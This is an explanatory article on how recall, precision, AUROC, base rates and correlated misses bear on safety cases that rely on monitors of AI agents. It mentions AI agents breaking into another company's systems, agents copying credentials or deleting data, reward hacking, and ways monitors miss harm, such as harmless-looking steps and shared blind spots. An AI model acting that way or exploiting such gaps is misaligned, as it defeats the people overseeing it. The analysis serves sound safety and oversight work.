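# Detector Metrics as Evidence in AI Safety Cases

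## Safety cases, monitors and the figures used to describe them

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Engineers have written safety cases for reactors, aircraft and railways for decades, and companies that build advanced AI have recently begun to write them too. An AI safety case can rest partly on a monitor, which is a detector that examines what an AI model does and raises an alarm at signs of harmful behaviour. Developers describe a monitor's quality mainly by its recall, precision and agreement with human labels. How well these figures support a safety claim depends on what they measure and on what else must be true for the claim to hold.

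### Claims, arguments and evidence

*Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (ASEMS, 2024), the UK Ministry of Defence's guidance for military projects, defines a safety case as a structured argument that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for "a given application ...". The argument covers one use in one setting, so it needs further work before it can be applied to another setting.

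The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), a guide for nuclear inspectors, distinguishes between the claims, evidence and arguments in a safety case. Claims are statements that can be shown to be true or false with appropriate confidence. One of the guide's examples is that reactor fuel keeps its integrity as a barrier to the release of fission products, in normal operation and in anticipated faults. Evidence is the facts that support a claim, such as calculations, test results and operating experience. Arguments are the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, such as an explanation of why a certain test method yields facts relevant to the fuel in the reactor. The guide states that evidence "has no value unless it is appropriately linked to a claim".

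Claims in a safety case usually form a hierarchy. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in template arguments for autonomous systems written for the UK defence laboratory Dstl, observe that a top claim such as "the system is adequately safe" is too vague for evidence to support or refute directly. The writer of a case therefore breaks it into narrower claims until evidence can settle each of the lowest ones. In a case for an AI agent, the top claim might be that the agent will not cause serious harm in a particular deployment. A narrower claim might be that a monitor will detect harmful behaviour in time for staff to stop it. A recall figure would be evidence for that narrower claim.

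*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) traces safety cases to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, say the UK nuclear industry was the first to formally introduce them, in 1965. Rail, defence and aviation adopted them later, and *MASSC Issue 3*, the UK manual for military air systems, includes a worked example of the same claim-argument-evidence pattern.

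The idea of safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, dates from about 2024. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers use them to explain why their systems are safe enough, and that companies and governments could build rules around them. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included safety cases in their safety frameworks, and the UK AI Security Institute has made them a research agenda. OpenAI took up the idea after its agents broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and called full safety cases an "aspirational north star".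 OpenAI's guidelines recommend live monitoring with high recall, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced.

Some safety engineers doubt that AI safety cases deserve to be called safety cases. Feakins and colleagues object that these cases call a model safe because its developer finds nothing wrong with it in tests around release. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout its development, with testing as one step among many. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give a reason why AI developers rely so heavily on tests. Engineers build an aircraft control system to a specification and can argue from the behaviour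 of its parts, whereas AI developers discover what a model can do only after training it. AI safety cases therefore rely less on deduction and more on induction and statistical inference, and measured figures are likely to matter more in them than in a safety case for a reactor.

### Monitors

A monitor takes a trajectory as input and returns a score or a verdict. A trajectory is the full record of one run of an AI agent: its messages, any visible reasoning, its tool calls and their results. Three kinds of monitor are common.

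A text classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to sort text into categories. It takes the text of the trajectory as input and returns a number, which is higher for text that resembles the harmful examples. Text classifiers take little compute to run, but they can use only what appears in the text, and they learn whatever distinguished the harmful training examples from the harmless ones, which may be style or topic.

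An activation probe is a small classifier, often little more than a weighted sum, that takes a language model's activations as input. Activations are the many internal numbers the model computes as it produces each token (a word or a piece of one). Because the model already computes these numbers, the probe can check every token with little extra computation.

A language-model reviewer is a second language model that receives the trajectory and written instructions on what to look for. It can take context into account, such as whether the user asked for the files that the agent deleted, and its operators can change what it looks for by rewriting a paragraph of the instructions. It takes much more compute per trajectory than a probe.

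Developers also combine different kinds of monitor. OpenAI's system starts with activation probes, which the company has set to catch as much as possible while accepting some false alarms, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. A language-model reviewer then examines the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If the reviewer flags something, an investigative agent reconstructs the sequence of events. A random 5% of the activity that the probes let through also gets further review so that OpenAI can find cases the probes missed. Some traffic, including frontier reinforcement learning runs, skips the probes and goes straight to the reviewer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that an earlier version added an estimated 20% to the computing power used by the monitored models.

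Each stage in a chain like this has its own figures, and so does the whole chain. Suppose a probe flags 95% of harmful trajectories and a reviewer confirms 90% of the harmful ones it receives. If we ignore random samples, the two together catch 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of harmful trajectories. A reader who sees a recall of 95% in a safety case therefore needs to know which stage it describes.

### One monitor and its test results

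In a hypothetical example, a developer's AI agents complete 1,000,000 trajectories a month, and a monitor reads all of them. In 100 of these, the agent does something harmful that nobody authorised, such as copying credentials or deleting data. The base rate, which is the share of all trajectories that are harmful, is therefore 0.01%, or one in 10,000. A real developer would not know how many trajectories were harmful, but the example assumes a number so that the rates can be calculated.

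Before deployment, the developer tested the monitor on a validation set of 400 other trajectories. Human reviewers had read each one and judged 200 harmful and 200 harmless. The developer treats these verdicts, called reference labels, as the truth when scoring the monitor, though reviewers can err. The results fit in a two-by-two table.

| | Labelled harmful | Labelled harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
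| Monitor flagged | 180 | 2 | 182 |
| Monitor did not flag | 20 | 198 | 218 |
| Total | 200 | 200 | 400 |

All the basic figures come from these four counts.

| Figure | Meaning | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall (also sensitivity, true positive rate) | Share of harmful cases that the monitor flags | 180 / 200 | 90% |
| Miss rate (false negative rate) | Share of harmful cases that it does not flag | 20 / 200 | 10% |
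| False alarm rate (false positive rate) | Share of harmless cases that it flags | 2 / 200 | 1% |
| Precision | Share of flagged cases that are harmful | 180 / 182 | 98.9% |
| Raw agreement (accuracy) | Share of all cases where monitor and label match | (180 + 198) / 400 | 94.5% |

Recall and precision are easy to confuse because they have the same numerator, the 180 harmful trajectories that the monitor flagged. Recall divides this by the total number of harmful trajectories to give the share that the monitor catches. Precision divides it by the number of alarms, so it tells the staff who respond to alarms how often one is right.

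Precision depends on the mix of harmful and harmless cases in the test set, because it is calculated from both columns of the first table. The 98.9% figure is partly due to a test set in which half the trajectories are harmful, compared with one in 10,000 in the developer's real traffic. Recall uses only the harmful column and the false alarm rate only the harmless column, so neither depends on how many cases of each kind the developer collected.

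Raw agreement also mixes the columns, and it has the further drawback of counting both kinds of error alike. Of the 22 disagreements here, 20 are missed harms and 2 are false alarms. A monitor with 2 missed harms and 20 false alarms would score the same 94.5%, though for most safety purposes it would be the better of the two. (Kappa, another common measure of agreement, corrects for the matches that chance alone would produce.)

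### Thresholds and AUROC

Most monitors produce a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which it triggers an alarm. The table describes the invented monitor at one threshold. Lowering the threshold can add alarms but cannot remove any, so neither recall nor the false alarm rate can fall. At a lower threshold, the same monitor might flag 190 of the harmful trajectories and 12 of the harmless ones, for a recall of 95% and a false alarm rate of 6%. A recall figure means little without the false alarm rate at the same threshold, because a monitor that flags everything has a recall of 100%.

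Researchers often want to describe a detector's scores before anyone has picked a threshold. The usual figure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one, with ties counted as half. The curve plots recall against the false alarm rate as the threshold moves. One can compute the AUROC by comparing every harmful case with every harmless case. Suppose three harmful cases score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two harmless cases score 0.5 and 0.4. The harmful case scores higher in four of the six pairs, lower in one and the same in one, so the AUROC is 4.5 / 6 = 0.75. Scores that carry no information about harm give an AUROC of about 0.5, and it reaches 1 when every harmful case scores higher than every harmless one.

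The invented monitor's two-by-two table is not enough to calculate its AUROC. The validation set contains 200 × 200 = 40,000 pairs of one harmful and one harmless case. In 180 × 198 = 35,640 of them, only the harmful case is above the threshold, so it scores higher. In 20 × 2 = 40 pairs, the order is reversed. In the remaining 4,320 pairs, both cases are on the same side of the threshold, and the table doesn't show which scored higher. The AUROC could be anywhere from 0.891, if the harmless case scored higher in all of those pairs, to 0.999, if the harmful case did.

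A monitor's AUROC does not determine its recall at any particular threshold. A deployed monitor raises alarms at the threshold the developer has set, so a safety case that cites only an AUROC omits how much harm the monitor catches and how many false alarms it raises at that threshold.

### From the cases measured to cases not yet seen

Every figure in the two tables is a descriptive statistic, which summarises cases already measured, in this case 400 trajectories that the developer has collected, labelled and scored. If the developer counted correctly and the labels are right, then the monitor did flag 180 of 200 harmful trajectories, whatever happens next month. An inference goes beyond the cases measured. For example, the developer might infer that the monitor will flag about 90 of next month's 100 harmful trajectories, which can turn out false even if every number in the validation report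 is correct.

"The monitor has 90% recall" can mean that the monitor caught 90% of the positive cases in a test or that it will catch 90% of those that occur in deployment, and the wording doesn't show which is meant.

A validation report gives a descriptive statistic about 200 harmful test trajectories. A safety case needs an inference from that statistic, because its claims concern the system in the place where it will run and the harm it could cause in the coming months. Older safety practice already requires evidence to support this kind of inference. The Office for Nuclear Regulation tells its inspectors to ask whether each piece of evidence gives compelling support for its claim "rather than just information", and whether it matches the real-world situation. Similarly, under ASEMS, a contractor who uses data from a system's earlier use should demonstrate that the data apply to the updated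 system.

For the invented monitor, part of the uncertainty comes from chance in the selection of test cases. Another 200 harmful trajectories from the same source might well have produced 175 flags, or 185. The rest comes from the possibility that real trajectories differ from the test ones, because the agents have new tasks or tools or the developer has replaced the model. Bloomfield and colleagues use the term "substitution" for an argument that moves from a claim about one thing to a claim about an equivalent thing, and their scheme requires a separate side claim to justify it. Applying the 90% recall from test trajectories to deployed ones is a substitution. The counts of 180 and 200 cannot establish the side claim, so the developer has to find other evidence that the two sets of trajectories are alike in the ways that affect detection. The developer also has to answer any defeater,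 meaning a specific reason why the step might fail even though the counts are right.

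## From a recall figure to a safety claim

Suppose the developer finds that evidence, and the monitor catches 90% of harmful trajectories in deployment as it did in testing. The safety case is still unfinished, because its top claim concerns harm and a monitor only raises alarms. The argument from "the monitor has 90% recall" to "serious harm is acceptably unlikely" needs six premises:

1. The monitor reads the activity in which harm could occur.
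2. The harm leaves signs in what the monitor reads.
3. The monitor's recall in deployment is as high as it was in testing.
4. Alarms reach a person or program able to stop the agent.
5. The response comes before the harm.
6. The risk that remains is below a limit stated in the safety case.

### What each premise requires

Coverage depends on how the developer has connected the monitor to its other systems. If a researcher starts an agent on an unconnected test server, the monitor never receives the trajectory. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company's earlier monitoring did not cover all training and use of models with tools.

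A monitor can also miss harm in activity that it does read. An agent might steal data through a series of steps that each look harmless, and a monitor that scores each step separately may flag none of them.

Recall can fall in deployment if real harmful cases differ from the test cases. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built for long tasks failed in new ways during limited internal use, and that the company's existing evaluations had not captured these failures.

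An alarm achieves nothing if it goes into a log that nobody reads, or if the person on duty has no authority to pause the agent. A reviewer may also dismiss a correct alarm as false. Testing this premise therefore means checking whether correct alarms lead to action.

How quick the response must be depends on the harm. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its system flags concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Staff on that schedule could interrupt an agent that needs three hours to copy a dataset, but not one that deletes a database in seconds. For fast harms, a developer can have the monitor block an action before it runs, though every false alarm then interrupts legitimate work.

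The last premise needs a number for the remaining risk and a limit to compare it with, both in the same unit.

### Expected unstopped events

A developer can express coverage, recall and timely response as probabilities and combine them:

Expected unstopped events = cases × base rate × (1 − coverage × recall × chance of timely response)

The number of cases multiplied by the base rate is the number of harmful events. Recall here includes the premise about visibility, because a monitor can only flag harm by luck if the harm leaves no signs. The chance of timely response is the chance that the alarm reaches someone able to act and that they act before the harm occurs.

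So far, we have assumed that the hypothetical monitor reads every trajectory. Suppose instead that 2 of the month's 100 harmful events occur in activity it doesn't read, and that staff stop the agent in time after 80% of correct alarms.

| What happens | Harmful events |
|---|---|
| The monitor does not read the trajectory | 2.0 |
| The monitor reads it but does not flag it (10% of 98) | 9.8 |
| The monitor flags it but the response is too late (20% of 88.2) | 17.6 |
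| Staff stop the agent in time | 70.6 |
| Total | 100 |

The product 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.80 is 0.706, so about 29 events a month go unstopped. A reader who saw only the 90% recall might expect 10.

Late responses account for more of the 29 unstopped events than missed detections do. Perfect recall would still leave about 22, whereas keeping the same monitor and raising timely response from 80% to 95% would leave about 16. If the safety case set a limit of 10 a month, the developer could not meet it by improving the detector alone.

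Each factor in the formula is conditional on the one before. Coverage is the share of harmful events that occur in activity the monitor reads, recall is the share of those that it flags, and timely response is the share of flagged events that staff stop. A figure measured on a different population can make the result badly wrong. For example, the monitor might read 98% of all trajectories while the unread 2% contain 20 of the 100 harmful ones, perhaps because the unmonitored agents have the widest permissions. The coverage in the formula should then be 80%, and about 42 events go unstopped. A response rate from drills with blatant attacks may also be too high for the ambiguous alarms that staff receive in practice.

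The formula also requires the number of harmful events, which a real developer does not know. Without it, coverage, recall and timely response support only the relative claim that monitoring cuts unstopped events to 29% of what they would be with no monitor. To claim an absolute limit, the developer needs separate evidence about how often the agents attempt something harmful. The absolute number also grows with use. If the agents' workload doubles and every rate stays the same, the expected number of unstopped events doubles to 59.

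An expected count gives every event the same weight. If one of the 29 events could be far worse than the rest, the developer should apply the formula to that kind of harm separately, with its own coverage, recall and response time.

### Monitors in series and in parallel

Developers often arrange monitors in series, so that each stage examines only what the previous stage flagged. This lowers recall but also reduces false alarms. If each of three stages flags 95% of the harmful cases that reach it, the chain flags 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%, of all harmful cases. If each stage also flags 10% of the harmless cases that reach it, the chain flags only 0.1% of all harmless cases.

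When monitors work in parallel, each checks every case and an alarm from any of them counts. This can raise recall, because a harmful case escapes only if every monitor misses it, but it can also produce more false alarms. Two monitors with 90% recall each miss 10% of harmful cases. If their misses are independent, together they miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. That multiplication isn't valid if the misses are correlated, and if both monitors miss exactly the same cases, the pair still misses 10%.

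Software engineers worked on this problem in the 1980s. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) studied systems that take a majority vote among several versions of a program, all written to the same specification. Engineers had hoped that versions written independently would also fail independently.

Eckhardt and Lee's model starts from a function θ(x), the proportion of programmers in some population whose version would fail on input x. It is high for inputs that most programmers find difficult. If two programmers are a random sample from this population, each one's version fails on x with probability θ(x), and both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs that occur in use gives:

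P(one version fails) = E[θ]

P(both versions fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Independence would give (E[θ])² alone. The extra term is the variance of θ, which is zero only if essentially all inputs are equally difficult. Otherwise, two versions fail together more often than independence predicts.

For monitors, x is a harmful trajectory and θ(x) is the chance that a monitor built in a certain way misses it. Suppose θ(x) is 0.02 for 90% of harmful cases and 0.82 for the other 10%. The overall miss rate is then 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.82 = 10%, the same as the invented monitor's. Two such monitors both miss a case with probability 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82² = 6.8%, so adding the second raises recall from 90% to about 93%. If their misses were independent, recall would rise to 99%.

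*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) explains why this kind of result occurs. Even when the two failures are independent on any particular input, the first failure is evidence that the input was difficult, which makes the second more likely. In the monitor example, 82% of the cases that the first monitor misses come from the difficult tenth, and the second monitor misses 68% of all the cases the first one misses.

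Littlewood and colleagues applied the model to software fault-finding methods such as testing and inspection. This is closer to monitoring than the original setting, because a method fails when it misses a fault. They showed that using one method twice finds fewer faults than it would if the two uses missed faults independently, unless every fault is equally hard for that method to find.

Using different methods can do better. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to versions developed in different ways, so that inputs which are difficult for one need not be difficult for the other. With a separate difficulty function for each method, the equation becomes:

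P(both fail) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

If the same cases are difficult for both methods, the covariance is positive and joint failures are more common than they would be under independence. They are less common if one method is strong where the other is weak, which makes the covariance negative. The table pairs the monitor from the example with three possible partners, each of which misses 10% of harmful cases overall.

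| Second monitor | Miss rate on the easier 90% | Miss rate on the difficult 10% | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same strengths and weaknesses | 2% | 82% | 6.8% |
| Equally good on all cases | 10% | 10% | 1.0% |
| Strong where the first is weak | 10.9% | 2% | 0.4% |

Three partners with the same recall thus leave very different numbers of harmful cases undetected. When monitors run in series, however, shared weaknesses reduce the number of missed cases. Two monitors like those in the first row both flag the same 87% of harmful cases, compared with 81% if their misses were independent, because they often miss the same cases.

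### How far real monitors share their misses

Littlewood and colleagues concede that better-than-independent results may be unlikely in practice for separately written programs. They find them more plausible for fault-detection methods, because engineers can aim different methods at different faults. A developer might similarly pair an activation probe with a language-model reviewer that reads only text, in the hope that they have different weaknesses. Even with different inputs, the two may share weaknesses if the developer trained or tuned both on the same examples of harm.

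Recent work on AI-written software gives some reason for caution about assuming that monitors fail independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) tested 48 programs, written with different combinations of AI model, agent software and programming language, on a million inputs. If the programs had failed independently, at least two would have been expected to fail on about 115 of those inputs, but at least two failed on 429. Programs that failed on the same inputs included ones written with different agents and in different languages, so changing tools did not reliably produce different mistakes. This is only indirect evidence about how often two monitors miss the same harm, because the study tested programs rather than monitors.

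*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) applies Eckhardt and Lee's model to AI systems that write software and AI systems that check it. If a common source of difficulty makes both more likely to err, the covariance cannot be negative. Systems built on the same model may also share its learned expectations, so the checker tends to overlook the flaws that the writer fails to avoid. An AI agent and a monitor built on the same language model could have this problem too. The paper proposes testing for this problem on cases with known flaws, using a ratio that equals 1 when failures are independent and exceeds 1 when they coincide more often. In the 6.8% example, joint misses are 6.8 times as common as independence predicts.

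Theory alone cannot supply this number for a given pair of monitors. Eckhardt and Lee noted that little evidence was available for estimating θ(x). Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, found clear evidence that diverse versions make software more reliable than a single version, but no agreement on how much. A developer with a validation set can count the harmful cases that both monitors miss. If each monitor misses 20 of the same 200 harmful trajectories, the expected number missed by both is 2 if the misses are independent, and 13 or 14 at the 6.8% rate in the example. The two recall figures are consistent with any number from 0 to 20. A safety case that relies on parallel monitors should therefore report the share of harmful cases that at least one of them flagged.

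A count of joint misses for two monitors does not show what a third would add. In the example, a third monitor of the same kind lowers joint misses only from 6.8% to 5.5%, and it takes twelve to get below 1%. More monitors would not help at all if the shared misses came from a fault that disables every monitor at once, such as a broken log. Reliability engineers often model such faults with a beta factor, the share of a component's failures that come from events affecting the whole redundant group. According to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), this is still the default approach in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems. The paper also compares failure models that agree on every pair of components but differ in how often larger groups fail together.

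Maintenance can make monitors more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version of a program more reliable but may make the versions less diverse. A developer who retrains two monitors on the same list of past misses may face a similar trade-off, and would need to recount joint misses afterwards.

### From safeguard tests to a risk estimate

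The formula for unstopped events takes the number of harmful attempts as fixed, but people who deliberately misuse a model can try again after a monitor blocks them. If each try had an independent 10% chance of getting past a monitor with 90% recall, someone who tried ten times would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) measures safeguards by the time it takes to evade them, which accounts for repeated attempts. Its hypothetical developer has an AI assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The developer trains the assistant to refuse dangerous requests, runs classifiers on requests and responses, checks users' identities, bans suspicious accounts, pays for reports of jailbreaks (inputs that defeat the safeguards) and patches known weaknesses every 24 hours. The safety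 case's top claim is that the assistant does not increase a certain class of risk above a threshold.

The developer first asks experts to write a set of harmful requests that represent the path to the harm. It then pays a red team, people who try to break the safeguards, to get the assistant to fulfil them. Each answer is scored from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the assistant would give without safeguards. The developer plots a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent for each red-team member. Members who would have been banned keep their accounts, but the developer adds the delay a ban would have caused to their time, using an estimate from a separate test. It then combines the curves and extrapolates from them.

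An "uplift model" turns this time into risk:

Annual risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the expected number of attempts a year, D is the expected damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how much time people invest in an attempt, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. The developer estimates p(t) for people with no assistant and for people whose assistant has no safeguards. Safeguards delay success by the time it takes to evade them. If a novice would need 100 days with an unguarded assistant to reach a given chance of success, and evading the safeguards takes another 150 days, the novice reaches the same chance after 250 days. The uplift is the annual risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the annual risk with no assistant.

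Some invented numbers show how the delay reduces risk. Suppose that novices make 50 attempts a year, and that an attempt with an unguarded assistant has a 10% chance of success if it lasts at least 100 days and no chance otherwise. If 30% of novices persist for 100 days, the expected number of successes is 50 × 0.30 × 0.10 = 1.5 a year. If only 2% would persist for 250 days, safeguards that add 150 days to the time required reduce the expected number to 50 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.1 a year. The estimate depends heavily on how many people would persist that long, which the red team's results do not measure. In Clymer and colleagues' method, experts estimate this number.

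Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model, "some of which are false", though they argue that a developer can make all of them conservative:

- Novices succeed only if they spend at least two weeks on an attempt.
- A fixed number of attempts occurs each year, spread evenly over time.
- Attempts are independent of one another.
- The assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes.
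- Novices make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards, but spend longer on them.
- Novices aim to fulfil a fixed number of requests a day and gain little from more.

Applying the test results to deployment requires separate support. The case includes claims that the harmful requests are representative, that the tested safeguards are no stronger than the deployed ones, that red-team members are on average more capable than novices, and that the assistant behaves in tests as it does in use. Some of the evidence is practical, such as how the developer pays and equips the red team, but several important claims rest on "expert assessment".

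The case also depends on how quickly the developer responds. The developer keeps testing after release and commits to fix the safeguards or restrict access within one month if it forecasts that risk will exceed the threshold. To check whether a month is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulate a jailbreak that suddenly appears and defeats every safeguard. In their example, risk takes three months to cross the threshold because novices need time to complete their attempts. The simulation assumes that the assistant then behaves as if it had no safeguards, that a novice's further progress depends only on the current chance of success and the assistant available, and that the jailbreak does not change the rate or timing of attempts. The last assumption could be too optimistic if news of a working jailbreak encouraged more people to try.

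Clymer and colleagues call the uplift model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and leave harms that happen quickly as an open problem. The model's output is therefore weak evidence that risk is below a particular number. The method is still more informative than a recall figure alone, because the developer must state who might cause the harm, how long they would keep trying and how fast the developer would have to respond, and critics can challenge each of these.

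### Deriving monitoring requirements from a safety case

The premises of a safety case are partly predictions, and they can become false after deployment. *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems* (Hawkins and Ryan Conmy, 2023) proposes using the safety case to decide what to monitor. The paper counts maintenance records and bug reports as monitors, as well as sensors and software.

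In their method, an engineer examines the claims, evidence and assumptions in the safety case and identifies what could happen in operation to defeat each one. The engineer writes each possibility as a challenge, such as "the observed performance in operation does not satisfy" the requirement, and identifies the evidence that would show the challenge to be true. For each piece of this evidence, the engineer specifies what to monitor, how to judge it, and what result triggers a review.

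Hawkins and Ryan Conmy illustrate this with a self-driving vehicle's object detector. To challenge the claim that it performs well enough, they count missed pedestrians per 1,000 miles across the fleet and trigger a review when the rate exceeds the test result by 10%. Test performance comfortably exceeded the safety requirement, so the trigger comes before the vehicles breach it. Other triggers include camera images unlike those in the tests, an unapproved software version and more than six months since the last camera calibration.

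The same method works for the argument about the invented agent monitor. The triggers below are illustrative.

| Premise | What to record | Trigger for review |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor covers 98% of harmful events | Agent runs in server logs that have no monitor score, with the permissions of each agent | Any unmonitored agent with access to credentials |
| Harm leaves signs in the trajectory | Harmful events that staff discover by other means | Any event with no sign of harm in its trajectory |
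| Recall is 90% in deployment | Share of planted harmful test cases that the monitor flags | Miss rate above 11%, or a new version of the agents' model |
| Staff respond in time to 80% of correct alarms | Time from alarm to pause, in drills and real events | More than 20% of responses too late |
| Remaining risk is below the limit | Number of agent runs and known harmful events | Growth beyond the volume assumed in the safety case |

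The row on recall uses planted cases because the developer cannot count misses directly. If the monitor read all 1,000,000 trajectories, its 10 misses would be among the roughly 990,000 it did not flag. A reviewer who read 1,000 of these at random would have about a 1% chance of finding any of the misses. Planted cases avoid this problem, but they are useful only if they resemble the harm the agents might cause.

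A new model version belongs in the same row, even though it does not show that recall has fallen. Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe that a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt it. A measured recall of 70% in deployment would rebut the claim of 90%, whereas a new model version would undercut it until the developer retested the monitor. Lee and colleagues point out that organisations that build on another company's model may not control when it changes, so they need a way to notice updates.

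When a trigger occurs, Hawkins and Ryan Conmy recommend assessing every part of the safety case that it could affect. If the operator finds a good answer, for example that another system compensates for the shortfall, the operator should add it to the argument. Otherwise the operator has to limit where or how the system runs or, in an extreme case, take the whole fleet out of service. For the invented agents, this could mean withdrawing their access to credentials until the developer has restored coverage or measured recall again.

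## Precision, recall and the rate of harm in real use

The invented monitor had a precision of 98.9% in testing, where half the trajectories were harmful. In the developer's real traffic, one in 10,000 is harmful. Suppose the monitor reads all of this traffic and keeps its 90% recall and 1% false alarm rate. A month of deployment then gives these counts:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
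| Monitor flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| Monitor did not flag | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms are correct, so precision is 0.9%. The monitor still flags 90% of harmful trajectories and 1% of harmless ones, as it did in the test. Precision is lower because harmless trajectories now outnumber harmful ones by almost 10,000 to one, so there are far more false alarms than correct ones.

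### Precision and the base rate

Bayes' rule gives precision for any base rate. If r is recall, f is the false alarm rate and b is the base rate, then a share r × b of all cases are harmful and flagged, and a share f × (1 − b) are harmless and flagged. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

Precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

The invented monitor's precision in deployment is 0.9 × 0.0001 / (0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999), or 0.9%. The next table applies the formula to the same monitor at other base rates. The last two columns compare the trajectories it does not flag with all trajectories.

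| Base rate | Precision | Harmless share of unflagged cases | Harmless share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98.9% | 90.8% | 50% |
| 10% | 90.9% | 98.9% | 90% |
| 1% | 47.6% | 99.9% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 8.3% | 99.99% | 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.9% | 99.999% | 99.99% |

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) considered software that detects break-ins to computer networks. His example was a small installation that produces 1,000,000 log records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be correct. He concluded that the false alarm rate, rather than recall, limits how useful such a detector can be.

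The same is true of the invented monitor. Perfect recall would raise its precision only from 0.9% to 1.0%, while halving the false alarm rate would almost double it. For half of its alarms to be correct at 90% recall, the false alarm rate would need to be about 0.009%, less than a hundredth of what the developer measured.

A test set with few harmless cases is a poor guide to precision in deployment. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) reports 100% precision for a monitor that checks agents' actions against formal rules, such as rules about consent. Each of its case studies used 400 attack dialogues and 50 harmless ones, and the monitor raised no alarms on the harmless ones. A monitor with an actual false alarm rate of 1% would have about a 60% chance of raising no alarms in 50 harmless dialogues, but its precision in the invented developer's traffic would be only about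 1%.

People often misjudge these probabilities. *Explaining computation of predictive values* cites an earlier study in which 95 of 100 physicians put the chance that a positive mammogram means cancer at 70–80%, when the correct figure was 7.8%. Presenting the information as counts of people seems to help. In *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, a randomised trial with medical and psychology students, 36% of those given counts calculated precision correctly, compared with 22% of those given odds and likelihood ratios (recall divided by the false alarm rate). Since most students got it wrong even with counts, a safety case should state the expected precision as well as the counts behind it.

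The name of a figure can mislead too. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that researchers use "false alarm rate" for several different quantities. For the invented monitor in deployment, these definitions give:

- 1%, if it means the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags;
- 99.1%, if it means the share of alarms that are false;
- 10%, if it means the share of harmful cases that the monitor misses;
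- 5.5%, if it means the average of the miss rate and the share of harmless cases flagged.

### When recall and the false alarm rate also change

The discussion so far has assumed that only the base rate differs between the test and deployment. Medical textbooks often treat recall and the false alarm rate as fixed properties of a diagnostic test. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* calls them stable "for all intents and purposes", but says they can vary indirectly with how common a disease is.

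*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* shows how large this variation can be. In one of its simulations, a person has a disease if some underlying quantity exceeds a fixed cut-off. When the average of that quantity falls, fewer people have the disease, and those who do tend to be closer to the cut-off, so the test misses more of them. Recall and the share of healthy people correctly cleared each varied by 30%. Similarly, a monitor tested on blatant misbehaviour could have lower recall in real use if the rare harmful trajectories there are mostly borderline.

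The false alarm rate also depends on which harmless cases the developer counts. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) studies monitors for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score by manipulating the scoring instead of doing the task. The paper reports false alarms separately for agents that honestly failed and agents that honestly succeeded, because a monitor might mistake failure for cheating. Its main success criterion allows false alarms on up to 20% of honest failures. That limit may be strict enough for a study of whether monitors can tell failure from cheating. But if a tenth of the invented developer's agents failed honestly, the same limit would allow about 20,000 false alarms a month from those failures alone.

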